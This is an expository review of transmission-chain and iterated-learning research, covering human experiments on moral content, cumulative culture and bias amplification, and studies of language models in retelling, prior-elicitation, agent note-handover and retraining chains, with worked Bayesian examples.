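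*Social transmission favours the 'morally good' over the 'merely arousing'* (Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues, 2019) used transmission chains to test three competing hypotheses about moral content. People might pass on any moral content better than other content. They might pass on morally bad content best, because people often pay more attention to negative information, or morally good content best, because they favour information about helpful behaviour.

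The results supported the last hypothesis. Participants passed on morally good content more faithfully than either neutral or morally bad content. A second study repeated the experiment while measuring participants' electrodermal activity, changes in the skin that indicate physiological arousal, and found the same advantage for good content. It also found that participants passed on more arousing material less faithfully. This seems to conflict with the experiments on disgust, since disgusting stories are presumably arousing too, although the two sets of stories differed in other ways.

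Stubbersfield and colleagues suggest that people talk about virtue partly to avoid making a bad impression and to get on with others. If so, virtuous deeds could accumulate in a chain because of how its members want to appear, whatever they privately think is right. The experiment also measured how well different content survived, so it doesn't show that people turn bad deeds into good ones as they retell them. Participants only passed on what they had read, so the results don't show how their moral judgements would change if they revised them repeatedly.

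## Chains that also receive evidence from the world

In a closed chain, the only input after the seed is the learners' own output. Most real learners also observe the world directly. A child who hears the word "dog" also sees dogs, and a student who inherits a theory can test it. A chain that takes in new evidence is an open chain, and it need not converge on the prior.

### One signal from a predecessor and one from the world

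Suppose A and B still have priors of 0.7 and 0.3, but B is now true. Each learner receives one signal from the previous learner and one from the world, and the signal from the world is "b" nine times out of ten. The learner assumes the two signals are independent and each 90 per cent reliable, then samples from the posterior.

Two "b"s give B a posterior of 0.972, and two "a"s give it 0.005. If the signals disagree they cancel out, and B keeps its prior of 0.3. The chance that the next learner adopts B is therefore

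```
after a learner who holds B:  0.81 × 0.972 + 0.18 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.841
after a learner who holds A:  0.09 × 0.972 + 0.82 × 0.3 + 0.09 × 0.005 = 0.334
```

The rate of moving into B is 0.334 and the rate of moving out is 0.159, so the share of learners who hold B settles at 0.334/0.493, or about 68 per cent. This is much higher than the 30 per cent in the closed chain, because learners now also receive evidence from the world. But a lone learner who sees one signal from the world and has no predecessor adopts B about 72 per cent of the time, so learners in the chain do slightly worse even though they have the same evidence and a predecessor's advice.

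They do worse because the prior enters the calculation repeatedly. The predecessor leaned towards A partly because of the prior, but the next learner treats the predecessor's signal as fresh evidence and then applies the same prior again. In the long run, predecessors' signals are right only 64 per cent of the time, while learners trust them as if they were right 90 per cent of the time.

Changing the prior confirms this. If A and B start out equally likely, the chain and the lone learner both reach 0.82. If the prior for B is 0.7, the chain reaches 0.91 and the lone learner 0.88. Counting the prior repeatedly therefore improves accuracy if the prior favours the truth and reduces it if the prior favours the wrong hypothesis.

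In this set-up, even a predecessor who certainly holds B sends a signal that is right only nine times in ten. The predecessor's advice therefore can't give the learner more evidence than one extra observation of the world, however long the chain has run.

If learners instead pass on their full degree of belief, and each one uses the predecessor's posterior as their own prior, the original prior enters only once, at the start of the chain. The signals from the world accumulate, so the tenth learner has in effect seen ten of them.

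| World signals per learner | Lone learner | Long chain, one signal passed on | Tenth learner, full beliefs passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.95 | above 0.9999 |

The figures are the chances that a sampler adopts B. With three world signals, the chain that passes on one signal does a little better than the lone learner, because predecessors are now right often enough for their signals to help. But it is still below the 0.954 that a lone learner would reach with four world signals.

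The outcome of an open chain therefore depends on whether evidence enters it, how strong that evidence is, and whether what learners pass on preserves it. The learners in the second row all see equally good evidence and use Bayes' rule, so only what they tell each other determines whether they end up nearly certain of the truth or no better off than someone working alone.

### Passing on beliefs or conclusions

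Beppu and Griffiths studied this difference in 2009, using Bayesian models and experiments with people. They asked when a chain produces a "cultural ratchet", in which each generation keeps what earlier ones discovered and adds to it.

*Cultural evolution with sparse testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which participants had to learn a function, as in the experiments with bars and lines. In one condition, they received examples from the world mixed with examples their predecessor had produced, with nothing to distinguish the two kinds. People at the end of these chains did no better than people who saw only the examples from the world. In the other condition, each participant passed on a whole theory of how the function worked, and the chains eventually reached the correct theory.

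The mathematical result is stronger when learners pass on their full posterior. The chain then approaches certainty about the truth, however little each learner sees, because passing on a full posterior is equivalent to handing over all the evidence that anyone in the chain has seen. The result assumes that the learners' prior doesn't rule out the truth and that the evidence can distinguish it from the alternatives.

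Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, objects that knowledge must be able to accumulate without anyone communicating beliefs about hypotheses. Otherwise, she argues, we couldn't explain how people became able to communicate such beliefs. She adds that Kirby's simulations already show accumulation without such communication.

Her argument counts against the claim that accumulation always requires communicating beliefs. The abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography makes the narrower claim that merely observing other learners' behaviour isn't enough, whereas communicating how plausible different hypotheses are can be. The languages in Kirby's simulations accumulate structure, but there is no correct language for learners to find, so the simulations don't show learners getting closer to a fact about the world.

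People rarely report their whole posterior, but they often tell each other more than a few unlabelled examples. Whalen and colleagues tested an intermediate case, in which each person passes on a single complete conclusion. Participants had to decide which of eight blocks were "blickets". They saw two, four or six of the blocks tested on a machine that lit up 90 per cent of the time for a blicket and 10 per cent of the time for any other block. They also saw how the previous participant had sorted all eight.

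The researchers recruited 927 people for 45 chains. The true categories were Type I, II or VI, from the same difficulty ranking as the amoeba categories. Chains ran for 30 generations when each person saw two blocks tested, 15 when they saw four and 10 when they saw six, so that every chain received about the same total amount of evidence.

Their model predicted that accuracy would improve for a few generations and then level off, in some cases well short of the right answer. The results broadly agreed. With two tested blocks, people in the next five generations made fewer errors than the first learners. With four, accuracy on the harder categories kept improving for up to ten generations and then stopped. With six, people could do well without help, and the previous participant's answer made little difference. The comparison with the first learners is rough because each condition had only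 five of them.

### When the world shapes a language

Evidence from the world can change where a chain ends even if there is no right answer. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem assumes that no language makes any object more likely than another. Perfors and Navarro (2011) drop that assumption in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*. They suggest that people expect words to fit the things around them. Seeing many small objects and many large ones, with few in between, would then already make a language with words for "small" and "large" more plausible.

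If P(h|x) is the probability that a learner gives language h after seeing objects x but before hearing any words, and Q(x) is how often the world presents those objects, the long-run share of h is approximately

```
Σ_x P(h|x) Q(x)
```

This is what learners would believe on average if they saw the objects but had no predecessors. It depends on the world as well as the prior.

The approximation requires each learner's sample to be representative, meaning that it leads to roughly the same beliefs as the average sample would. Perfors and Navarro call this a relatively weak assumption, but it fails when samples are small. For A and B with one world signal, the formula gives 0.72, the lone learner's value, instead of the true 0.68, because a learner who sees an "a" has very different beliefs from one who sees a "b".

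The experiment used made-up names for 36 squares that differed in size and in shade from black to white. In one condition, both features varied evenly. In another, the sizes fell into a small group and a large group, and in a third, the shades fell into a dark group and a light group. Each condition had two chains of 20 people, and the first person in each chain learned 36 random words.

The number of words dropped quickly in every chain. The researchers then compared the final languages with ideal divisions by size and by shade, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a chance one. The languages scored 0.70 for size and 0.08 for shade when the sizes formed groups, and 0.07 for size and 0.70 for shade when the shades formed groups. In the even condition, both scores were close to zero.

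Perfors and Navarro acknowledge that two chains per condition is very few, though the two chains in each condition agreed. A defender of the original theorem could also say that people have a prior about how to name any given set of squares, and that each condition revealed a different part of that prior. Perfors and Navarro reply that this explanation works only if all learners have seen the same things. In their experiment, everyone in a condition had seen the same 36 squares by the end of the session, so the results don't rule out the explanation.

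On either reading, someone who knew people's general preferences but not what those people had been looking at would have predicted these languages wrongly. New experiences could likewise steer a person's reflection on values, whether or not those experiences are evidence of anything moral.

### Biases that limit improvement

A chain can receive good evidence for ever and still stop short of the best answer. Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, model learners who inherit a design, misremember it slightly in the direction of their prior, and then improve it a little by trial and error. In each generation, the prior pulls the design one way and the feedback pulls it another. If the best design lies at the top of a single smooth hill, the average design settles where the pulls balance:

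```
long-run average = prior mean + β × (best design − prior mean)
```

The number β lies between 0 and 1. It is higher when people remember designs accurately, have weak expectations, improve quickly or face a steep hill. These factors don't change with the length of the chain, so once the average has settled, further generations don't bring it any closer to the best design.

The researchers tested the model with 1,000 people, running 25 chains of ten in each of four environments. Each environment had a different best arrowhead. Participants saw the previous person's virtual arrowhead for three seconds and rebuilt it from memory, using sliders for its width and length. They then tried four variations, learning after each how many calories it would bring in on a hunt, up to a maximum of 1,000, and submitted a final design.

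Another 250 people in closed chains reproduced arrowheads without hunting, so that the prior could be measured separately. The average of their designs served as an estimate of the arrowhead people expect.

| Best width's distance from expected width (pixels) | Best length's distance from expected length (pixels) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 11.8 | 7.5 | 950 |
| 28.2 | 7.5 | 934 |
| 11.8 | 32.5 | 883 |
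| 28.2 | 32.5 | 856 |

People did worse when the best arrowhead was further from the one they expected, although the difference between the two lowest scores wasn't statistically significant. Scores stopped improving after about three generations. The estimate of β was about a third for both width and length, meaning the final designs were only about a third of the way from the expected arrowhead to the best one.

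The feedback still helped, since the hunters' arrowheads scored higher in all four environments than those from the closed chains would have. Simulated learners who inherited designs without any bias and kept the best of four random variations found the best arrowhead in every environment, so the scoring itself didn't put it out of reach.

This is also a useful test of closed chains as a way to measure priors, because the estimate from one group predicted how other people would do on a different task. The estimate may partly reflect how people use sliders rather than what they expect of arrowheads, since the expected design was close to the middle of the range the sliders allowed. The prediction works either way, because the same habit would affect the hunters.

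### Chains of game players

In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) gave people a much richer way to pass on what they knew. Eighty participants formed ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives per game, and then wrote a message to the next player. The message box already contained the message they had received, which they could edit, extend or delete. They earned a bonus for their own performance and for the next player's.

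The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and the number rose by about 1.5 with each generation. Later players also needed fewer key presses to finish a level. The typical message grew from two sentences to six. Early messages mostly described how the game worked and what to do, and later ones tended to add more general strategies.

The researchers compared the chains with people who had played the same games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the chains reached about the same level as the lone players after about the same number of lives. Dividing the experience among eight people therefore did little to reduce performance.

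The editable message probably explains part of this success. When a player did badly, earlier advice often stayed in the message, so the next player could recover at once. Players who did well also made more changes than players who did badly, so the message drew more heavily on people who understood the game. Tessler and colleagues warn that chains might not accumulate knowledge in the same way if every player had to write a message from scratch.

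### Handing over unfinished work

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) adapted this design for AI agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many steps. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agents often have to continue from a short summary of earlier work.

Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are set as two of the lamps indicate and the agent has already made one other move. The layout changes with every life, so a memorised sequence of moves is useless to the next agent, but the rules stay the same. Each life earns between 0 and 5 marks. All six models Liu tested averaged at least 4.6 when given the rules in at most 300 characters.

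Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered all of them with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. The eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did after 2.5 to 4 lives, depending on the model.

To find out where the knowledge was lost, Liu changed what agents received and what the note writers could read. These are the average marks for a model called gpt-6.1-sol in lives five to eight, on the ten worlds where it had lost the most.

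| Arrangement | Average marks |
|---|---|
| Each note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Each note written from the full record of all lives so far | 3.47 |
| Each agent given the full record instead of a note | 4.29 |
| One agent that plays all eight lives | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as the agent whose history it recorded, so changing agents did not itself reduce performance. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Writers who could read the full record, under the same 300-character limit, recovered 70 per cent of the loss for this model and 82 per cent for gpt-6-astra, but only 40 per cent for a weaker model.

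These percentages probably exaggerate the effect, because they come from worlds that Liu selected for their large losses. Across all 56 worlds, gpt-6.1-sol still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost, or about 60 per cent.

The notes preserved conclusions well. When one of gpt-6.1-sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so 89 per cent of the time. But when a rule was missing, the next note supplied it only 14 per cent of the time. An agent can discover some rules only by comparing several lives. An agent that had seen one life often didn't know which details would matter later, so it left them out, and later agents couldn't make the comparison.

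This shows a practical limit on passing on full beliefs. In the example with A and B, a single number preserves all the evidence because every learner knows both hypotheses from the start. But an agent can't pass on its degree of belief in a rule it hasn't thought of, so it would have to pass on the observations themselves.

Liu's chains did worse than single agents, but Tessler and colleagues' human chains kept up with lone players. Being able to edit the message doesn't seem to explain the difference, since asking gpt-6.1-sol to revise the inherited note only raised its average from 1.65 to 1.98. Liu points out that many of the worlds take more than one life to work out, and that agents couldn't pass on routes. People haven't yet tried the same worlds, so we can't tell whether working in a chain would hurt them less than it hurt the agents.

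### Choosing which judgements to pass on

Another way to improve a chain, besides passing on more, is to change which judgements the next generation sees. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Bias amplification in experimental social networks is reduced by resampling*. Participants saw 100 green and blue dots for one second and judged which colour was more common, earning money for correct answers. The researchers also paid some of them for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. This gave them a reason to hope for that colour but no reason to answer differently.

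The first experiment had 2,400 participants, in successive groups of eight. Some worked alone, while others also saw how many people in the previous group had chosen each colour for the same dots.

| Condition | Chose the colour they were paid for, or an assigned colour if not paid | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, not paid by colour | 52.6% | 60.4% |
| Alone, paid by colour | 56.2% | 60.8% |
| Saw others' answers, not paid by colour | 51.2% | 65.4% |
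| Saw others' answers, paid by colour | 61.8% | 64.6% |

Seeing other people's answers made participants more accurate, but also more biased if everyone in the network had the same reason to hope for one colour. In the study's Bayesian model, the dots and the bias affect a person's answer in the same way, so a network that amplifies one also amplifies the other. The prior is again counted repeatedly, here in groups of eight. Improving accuracy along a chain therefore isn't evidence that its members' bias is shrinking.

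Their remedy is based on importance sampling, a statistical method. It weights each judgement by the probability that an unbiased person would have made it, divided by the probability that the person who made it would do so.

Suppose eight people look at dots that an unbiased person would find evenly balanced, but each has a 70 per cent chance of answering "green". Six of them answer "green" and two answer "blue". Each "green" gets a weight of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and each "blue" gets 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. The computer then draws eight answers according to these weights to show the next group. On average, 4.5 will be "green" instead of six. Every answer shown comes from a real member of the network, and nobody needs to know which colour is more common.

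In a second experiment, with 2,464 people, this resampling reduced the amplification of bias and kept the benefits of sharing information.

However, the method needs a standard for what counts as unbiased. Hardy and colleagues could assume that the average bias was zero because they had paid equal numbers of people for green and for blue. For other settings, they suggest using the whole population's average as the standard. That would correct a network whose members lean further one way than everyone else, but it would leave in place any bias that the whole population shares.

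## Chains of language models

A language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Researchers have replaced the people in transmission chains with language models in three ways that are easy to confuse.

In a retelling chain, a model rewrites a text, then rewrites the result, and so on. In a prior-elicitation chain, a model makes an estimate, the experimenter generates new data from it, and the model estimates again. The model stays the same in both cases. In a retraining chain, the text one model produces becomes training material for the next, so the learner changes as well.

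Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, which companies have since replaced several times. Current models may not have the same biases, but the arguments about what a chain can reveal don't depend on the model's age.

### Retelling chains

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT the material from five earlier chain experiments with people. They asked the January 2023 version to summarise each story and make it shorter, then to do the same with its own summary. They ran five chains of three steps for each experiment.

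ChatGPT kept the same kinds of detail that people had kept. In one story, a wife cooks for her husband's boss, which fits a gender stereotype, and goes out for drinks with friends beforehand, which doesn't. Details that fitted the stereotype survived more often, by about 6 percentage points. Negative events had an advantage of about 12 points over positive ones, and social information had a 32-point advantage over other information. Warnings about a product's dangers had the largest advantage, 52 points over other statements about the product.

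Ambiguous details mostly turned negative. In the original version of one story, for example, a man takes an old woman's bag, and it is unclear whether he is helping or robbing her.

Apart from these ambiguous details, the chains show only what survives summarising, because the model was told to leave things out. Most of the change came in the first step, and the text stayed nearly the same after that. Acerbi and Stubbersfield point out that a single summary would have been enough to reveal the biases. Three steps are also too few to show where a long chain would settle.

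*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also counts what retellers invent, which the method above misses. People invented more than ChatGPT did, and some changed whose point of view the story took, even late in a chain. The emotions in the retellings, as rated by 1,068 people, were stable overall. The two studies need not conflict, because negative details may survive better while new material makes up for the difference.

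Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran much longer chains in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. Six models each received 20 texts written by people, and each chain repeated one instruction for 50 generations. The instruction was to rephrase the text, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. The researchers scored every text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

They borrowed the idea of an attractor from Sperber's tradition and gave it a definition that they could measure. For each model, task and property, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's score at the end of a chain from its score at the start:

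```
final score = I + s × initial score
position of the attractor = I / (1 − s)
strength of the attractor = 1 − s
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intercept I is 6 and the slope s is 0.4 for reading difficulty. A text that starts at 20 falls to 14 after 50 generations and would fall to 11.6 after another 50. A text that starts at 5 rises to 8 after 50 generations. Both scores move towards 10, the only score that the line leaves unchanged. The strength is 0.6 because the distance from 10 shrinks by 60 per cent over 50 generations.

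Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Their definition is easy to meet, since any fitted line with a slope between −1 and 1 produces an attractor, however weak. A straight line also can't represent two attractors, yet the positivity of texts from both Llama 3 models clustered around two values.

Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. This makes sense, because a continuation can soon move away from the original, but a rephrasing has to preserve its meaning. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and its scores quickly gathered near zero. Length had weaker attractors, which differed between models. Texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini.

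The first output in a chain sometimes poorly predicted the fiftieth. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but Llama3-8B's was much less toxic after nine. Acerbi and Stubbersfield, however, saw little change after the first step, probably because repeated summarising soon leaves nothing to remove.

Perez and colleagues avoid calling their attractors priors, because they don't want to assume that language models have priors in the way people do. Their results support this caution, since the same model had different attractors under different instructions, and two models' attractors differed before and after the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. An attractor therefore describes a model with a particular instruction and training history.

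### Retelling with newer models

Repeated rewriting can also get stuck. If a model always picks the most probable next word, each text has exactly one successor. The number of texts below a given length is finite, so the chain must eventually settle on one text or enter a loop, and the seed may determine which. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) describes texts that models repeatedly translated into French and back. Many stabilised early, and some alternated between two nearly identical versions. When models rephrased texts and picked words at random according to their probabilities, some chains kept drifting while others still fell into short cycles. The paper's models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, date from 2024.

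In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either an original text or a version of it after 100 AI rewrites. Readers found the rewritten texts more polished and credible, although they contained less accurate information, fewer points of view and less emotion. Someone who judged the chain by how good its final text seemed would have approved of the result.

The closest evidence for models from 2026 comes from single rewrites. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a third model revise 300 personal narratives. When asked just to improve the text, all three models shifted each of the 13 measures of style in the same direction. The revisions used more varied vocabulary, more elaborate punctuation and fewer contractions, and they used the first person less. The average shift was large for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.29 standard deviations) and medium for GPT-5.4 (0.60).

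A change that always goes in the same direction could add up along a chain, as people's misplaced percentages did. But it could also stop after one step, once the text has the style the model prefers, so we can't tell from single rewrites how far a chain would go. The rewrites do suggest that mixing models from different companies would do little to cancel the drift in style.

### Asking a model the same question again and again

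Retelling chains show how a text changes, but they don't identify any hypothesis the model holds. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths tried to recover GPT-4's priors. "In-context" means that GPT-4 learned only from the text of each question, while the internal numbers set by its training stayed fixed.

For lifespans, Zhu and Griffiths reused the task that Lewandowsky and colleagues had given people, in which each predicted age at death becomes the upper limit for the next man's current age. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps with GPT-4 at a temperature of 1, the setting at which the model picks each word with the probability it has assigned to it.

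The lifespan chains converged after about two steps. For lifespans and five other everyday quantities, GPT-4's most common final answers matched those of people. The comparison was visual because the human data were available only as published graphs. The shapes of the distributions sometimes differed, most clearly for the reigns of pharaohs. Zhu and Griffiths say that people overestimate these reigns because they assume modern lifespans, and that GPT-4's answers were more appropriate.

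In a second task, GPT-4 estimated how strongly a protein and background causes switched on a gene, after reading how often the gene was on in 16 DNA fragments without the protein and in 16 with it. The model behind the task assumes that either cause can switch the gene on independently. If background causes do so 30 per cent of the time and the protein has a strength of 0.7, the gene is on in 1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.7), or 79 per cent, of the fragments with the protein. The computer generated the next set of fragments from GPT-4's estimates. In another version, the protein prevented the gene from switching on. The chains converged within about eight steps on priors that looked like people's.

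Here Zhu and Griffiths also tested the result outside the chain. They collected new judgements from GPT-4 with different numbers of fragments and checked which prior predicted them best.

| Prior | Correlation, protein switches gene on | Typical error | Correlation, protein switches gene off | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one from the chains | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| All strengths equally likely | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
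| Few causes, each strong | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

Most chain experiments lack this sort of independent evidence. But the prior from the chains has only a small advantage over one that treats all strengths as equally likely, and for preventive causes its typical error is slightly larger.

In the third task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. If it predicted 60, the next data were ten simulated flips of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. After 12 steps, most chains were close to all heads or all tails, giving a U-shaped distribution. Taken as a prior, this distribution would mean GPT-4 expects almost every coin to be completely biased.

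Zhu and Griffiths compare GPT-4's coin-flip result with the chains in which people learned two names for an object and one name disappeared. GPT-4's predictions followed the same pattern as those chains, but when Reali and Griffiths gave people coin flips, the people's predictions mostly moved back towards an even split.

### How a coin chain can produce a false prior

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, show that a model could produce the same U shape without any belief about coins, by repeating the proportion of heads it has just seen. After 7 heads in 10 flips, it would predict 70 in 100. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the proportion that makes the observed flips most probable, and it doesn't use a prior.

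If the last ten flips contained x heads, the computer now flips a coin that lands heads with probability x/10. Ten such flips can give any number of heads, but the average is still x:

```
average number of heads in the next ten flips = 10 × (x / 10) = x
```

After ten heads, the model predicts 100 out of 100, so every later flip is heads, and after no heads, every later flip is tails. From any other number of heads, there is always some chance of reaching one of these two states on the next step, so every chain eventually gets stuck in one.

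We can also work out how often each sink wins. The average number of heads across many chains never changes, so it must still equal the number in the seed, x₀, once all the chains have stopped. By then, each chain has either ten heads or none. If a share q of them have ten, the average is 10q, and therefore

```
q = x₀ / 10
```

Chains that start with three heads end with all heads 30 per cent of the time and all tails 70 per cent of the time. If the seeds are balanced around five heads, as they were in the experiment with GPT-4, the distribution of outcomes is a symmetrical U. About 60 per cent of chains that start from a fair coin reach one extreme within 12 steps.

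A sampler whose prior favoured completely biased coins would also produce a U-shaped distribution. Cui and Yu separate the two explanations by varying the seed. A chain of samplers should reach the same distribution from every seed, while the final share of heads in a chain of repeaters should rise in line with the share in the seed.

They tried this on six models from 2024, using the same questions as Zhu and Griffiths and a temperature of 1.

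| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the endpoint depend on the seed? |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | All heads or all tails | Yes, close to the predicted line |
| gpt-4o | Almost always all heads | No |
| Gemma-2-2B | Almost always all tails | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A bell shape around half heads | No |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mostly few heads | No |

When predicting life expectancy, all six models reached much the same distribution from every seed. Repeating the data would have looked absurd in this case, because it would have meant predicting that the man dies at his current age, which is the maximum likelihood estimate.

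The result for gpt-4o-mini shows that a temperature of 1 doesn't guarantee sampling from a posterior. At that temperature, a model chooses each answer with the probability it gives that answer, so if it gives nearly all the probability to one number, it will nearly always choose that number. Cui and Yu showed that the original experiment couldn't distinguish a real prior from a repeated proportion, but they didn't test GPT-4, so its U may still be real.

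### What the seed test misses

A chain can reach the same endpoint from every seed and still not end at the prior, as happened with the gpt-4o chains. According to Cui and Yu, the model mostly repeated the observed proportion but avoided predicting zero heads. Chains could therefore escape from all tails but not from all heads, and nearly all of them eventually got stuck on heads. The model's slight bias against answering "zero" had the same effect as a very strong belief, but Cui and Yu don't conclude that gpt-4o expects coins to land heads every time.

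They accept that a model which doesn't sample could in principle pass their test, but say that reaching the same endpoint from every seed typically indicates a specific prior. In the lifespan task, however, a maximiser that thinks death is most likely at about 80 would answer 80 for almost any age below that. After a few steps from any seed, its chain would give 80 every time, even if its prior spread over many ages. Asking the same question several times would help to rule this out, as with people.

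The results also depend on the experimenter's assumptions. Zhu and Griffiths used the same method to ask GPT-4 about future events, such as the arrival of superhuman AI. They gave it a year in which human-level AI arrives and asked when superhuman AI would follow. They then had a computer draw a new year for human-level AI at random between 2024 and GPT-4's answer, and repeated the question. The median final answer was 2042. Similar chains gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

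Suppose a model had no view about when any of this would happen and always answered "ten years after human-level AI". Each new starting year would on average fall halfway between 2024 and the last answer, and the model would then add ten years. The answers would settle around a median of about 2043 whatever the seed, so the chain would pass the seed test. But that date would come from the ten-year gap and the experimenter's rule for drawing years.

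Nothing shows that GPT-4 answered this way. But the theorem requires learners to understand how the data arise, and a model that predicts superhuman AI soon after human-level AI does not assume that every year since 2024 is equally likely. That assumption is reasonable for lifespans, and people know the right answer there independently, but neither is true for the date of superhuman AI.

### Training models on each other's text

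When language models learn from text that earlier models wrote, rare material disappears and the output becomes more uniform, a problem known as model collapse. In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) gives an example from machine translation that she and her colleagues studied before the term existed. Systems translating "president" into French used the masculine *président* far more often than the feminine *présidente*. When the researchers trained systems on such translations, the feminine plural *présidentes* vanished.

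The coin chain shows how this can happen without any preference against a form. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand of the words in a text, and the next model learns from a sample of 1,000 words. There is a 37 per cent chance that the sample doesn't contain the word. If it doesn't, a model that only reproduces the frequencies it has seen will never use the word, and neither will any later model in that chain, even though the word's average frequency across many chains stays the same.

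Vanmassenhove contrasts this loss with human transmission, which she says makes languages more systematic while keeping them expressive. The contrast is too sharp, because in Kirby, Cornish and Smith's artificial-language chains, one label also came to cover many pictures when nothing prevented it. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) treats the two cases alike and argues that repeated generation gradually makes text fit models' preferences better and people's preferences worse.

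*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) connects repeated training to the Bayesian theory. In this account, each generation starts with the same prior and learns from the text its predecessor produced. Tasks or feedback then rule out hypotheses that don't work, in what the paper calls the "interaction" phase. Finally, the model adopts the most probable remaining hypothesis and produces text for the next generation.

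These learners are maximisers, so the theorem about samplers doesn't apply to them. Ren and colleagues derive a different result, in which the learners eventually become certain of a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that pass the tasks. Repeated learning therefore turns a slight preference into a certainty, and the tasks can only control which preferences are available.

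This is too strong as a general claim about maximisers. In the earlier chain with priors of 0.7 and 0.3 and one signal per generation, maximisers continued to hold the less probable hypothesis half the time. The proof relies on the analogy with expectation-maximisation, which Griffiths and Kalish had found to be a rough guide for separate hypotheses. Ren and colleagues say their assumptions won't hold exactly in practice, but they expect the general trend to persist.

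Their argument does explain why amplifying a bias can be useful. Suppose a model slightly favours a good rule for answering questions over a bad one. If it samples its rule each time, nearly half its answers will follow the bad rule. It could always give its most probable answer instead, but then its answers would not vary. If a chain makes it nearly certain of the good rule, its answers can be both correct and varied.

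The same process causes harm when there are two good rules. The chain removes the rule with the lower prior, even if the difference is small. Ren and colleagues compare this to the loss of diversity in model collapse, and they suggest stopping the chain early or adding examples that follow the removed rule.

Existing work treats a model's learning from examples in its prompt as approximately Bayesian. The argument that retraining is also approximately Bayesian is less rigorous. Training on a predecessor's text makes that text more probable, so training should favour hypotheses that would have produced it. This gives the direction of the change but doesn't show that the model arrives at a posterior.

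### Ten generations of retraining

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the link by retraining two 2023 models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have about 7 billion adjustable numbers each. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, each continuing a short prompt, and the researchers trained the next model on those passages.

Each time, they trained the same base model afresh rather than continuing to train the latest model, so only the text passed down the chain. This matches the theorem's condition that all learners start with the same prior, and it keeps changes inside the models from accumulating.

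Guo and colleagues were mainly interested in compositional structure, which they measured by checking whether sentences with similar meanings also had similar forms. "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" describe the same kind of event with the same grammar, so pairs like this raise the score. They predicted that the score would first rise, as the models made the language more regular, and then fall, because nothing required the text to keep communicating anything. If the models only lost information, the score should fall from the start.

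The study compared three ways of selecting text for the next generation: keeping all of it, a random 70 per cent, or the 70 per cent that scored highest for quality. A larger model judged quality by testing whether one could answer questions from a passage, whether the passage was consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

| LLaMA-2-7B | Structure score at the start | After three generations | After ten generations |
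|---|---|---|---|
| All text kept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Best 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| All text kept, artificially regular seed | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Random selection ended at 0.33, statistically indistinguishable from keeping everything. The quality filter's benefit therefore came from which passages it removed rather than from removing 30 per cent of the text. Mistral-7B behaved much the same way. The filter's effect also held when a model from a different family did the scoring, so the filter wasn't just picking out text that resembled LLaMA's own.

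The third row is a control. The score might have risen at first only because the models cleaned up irregularities in ordinary text, so Guo and colleagues also started from 50,000 artificial passages that they had made as regular as they could. The score still rose before it fell, and they conclude that cleaning up can't explain the rise. But it rose by only 0.02, compared with 0.06 from ordinary text. The control clearly shows that the later fall doesn't depend on starting from irregular text, though it is weaker evidence about what caused the rise.

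Rare forms disappeared first, as the Bayesian models of irregular verbs would suggest. *Wrung* tended to become *wringed* by the third generation, while *went* was still used in 94 per cent of suitable contexts after ten generations. The rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept 32 per cent of its original diversity, and the most common quarter kept 88 per cent. Constructions whose use depends on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted about four generations on average, compared with nearly nine for basic sentence patterns.

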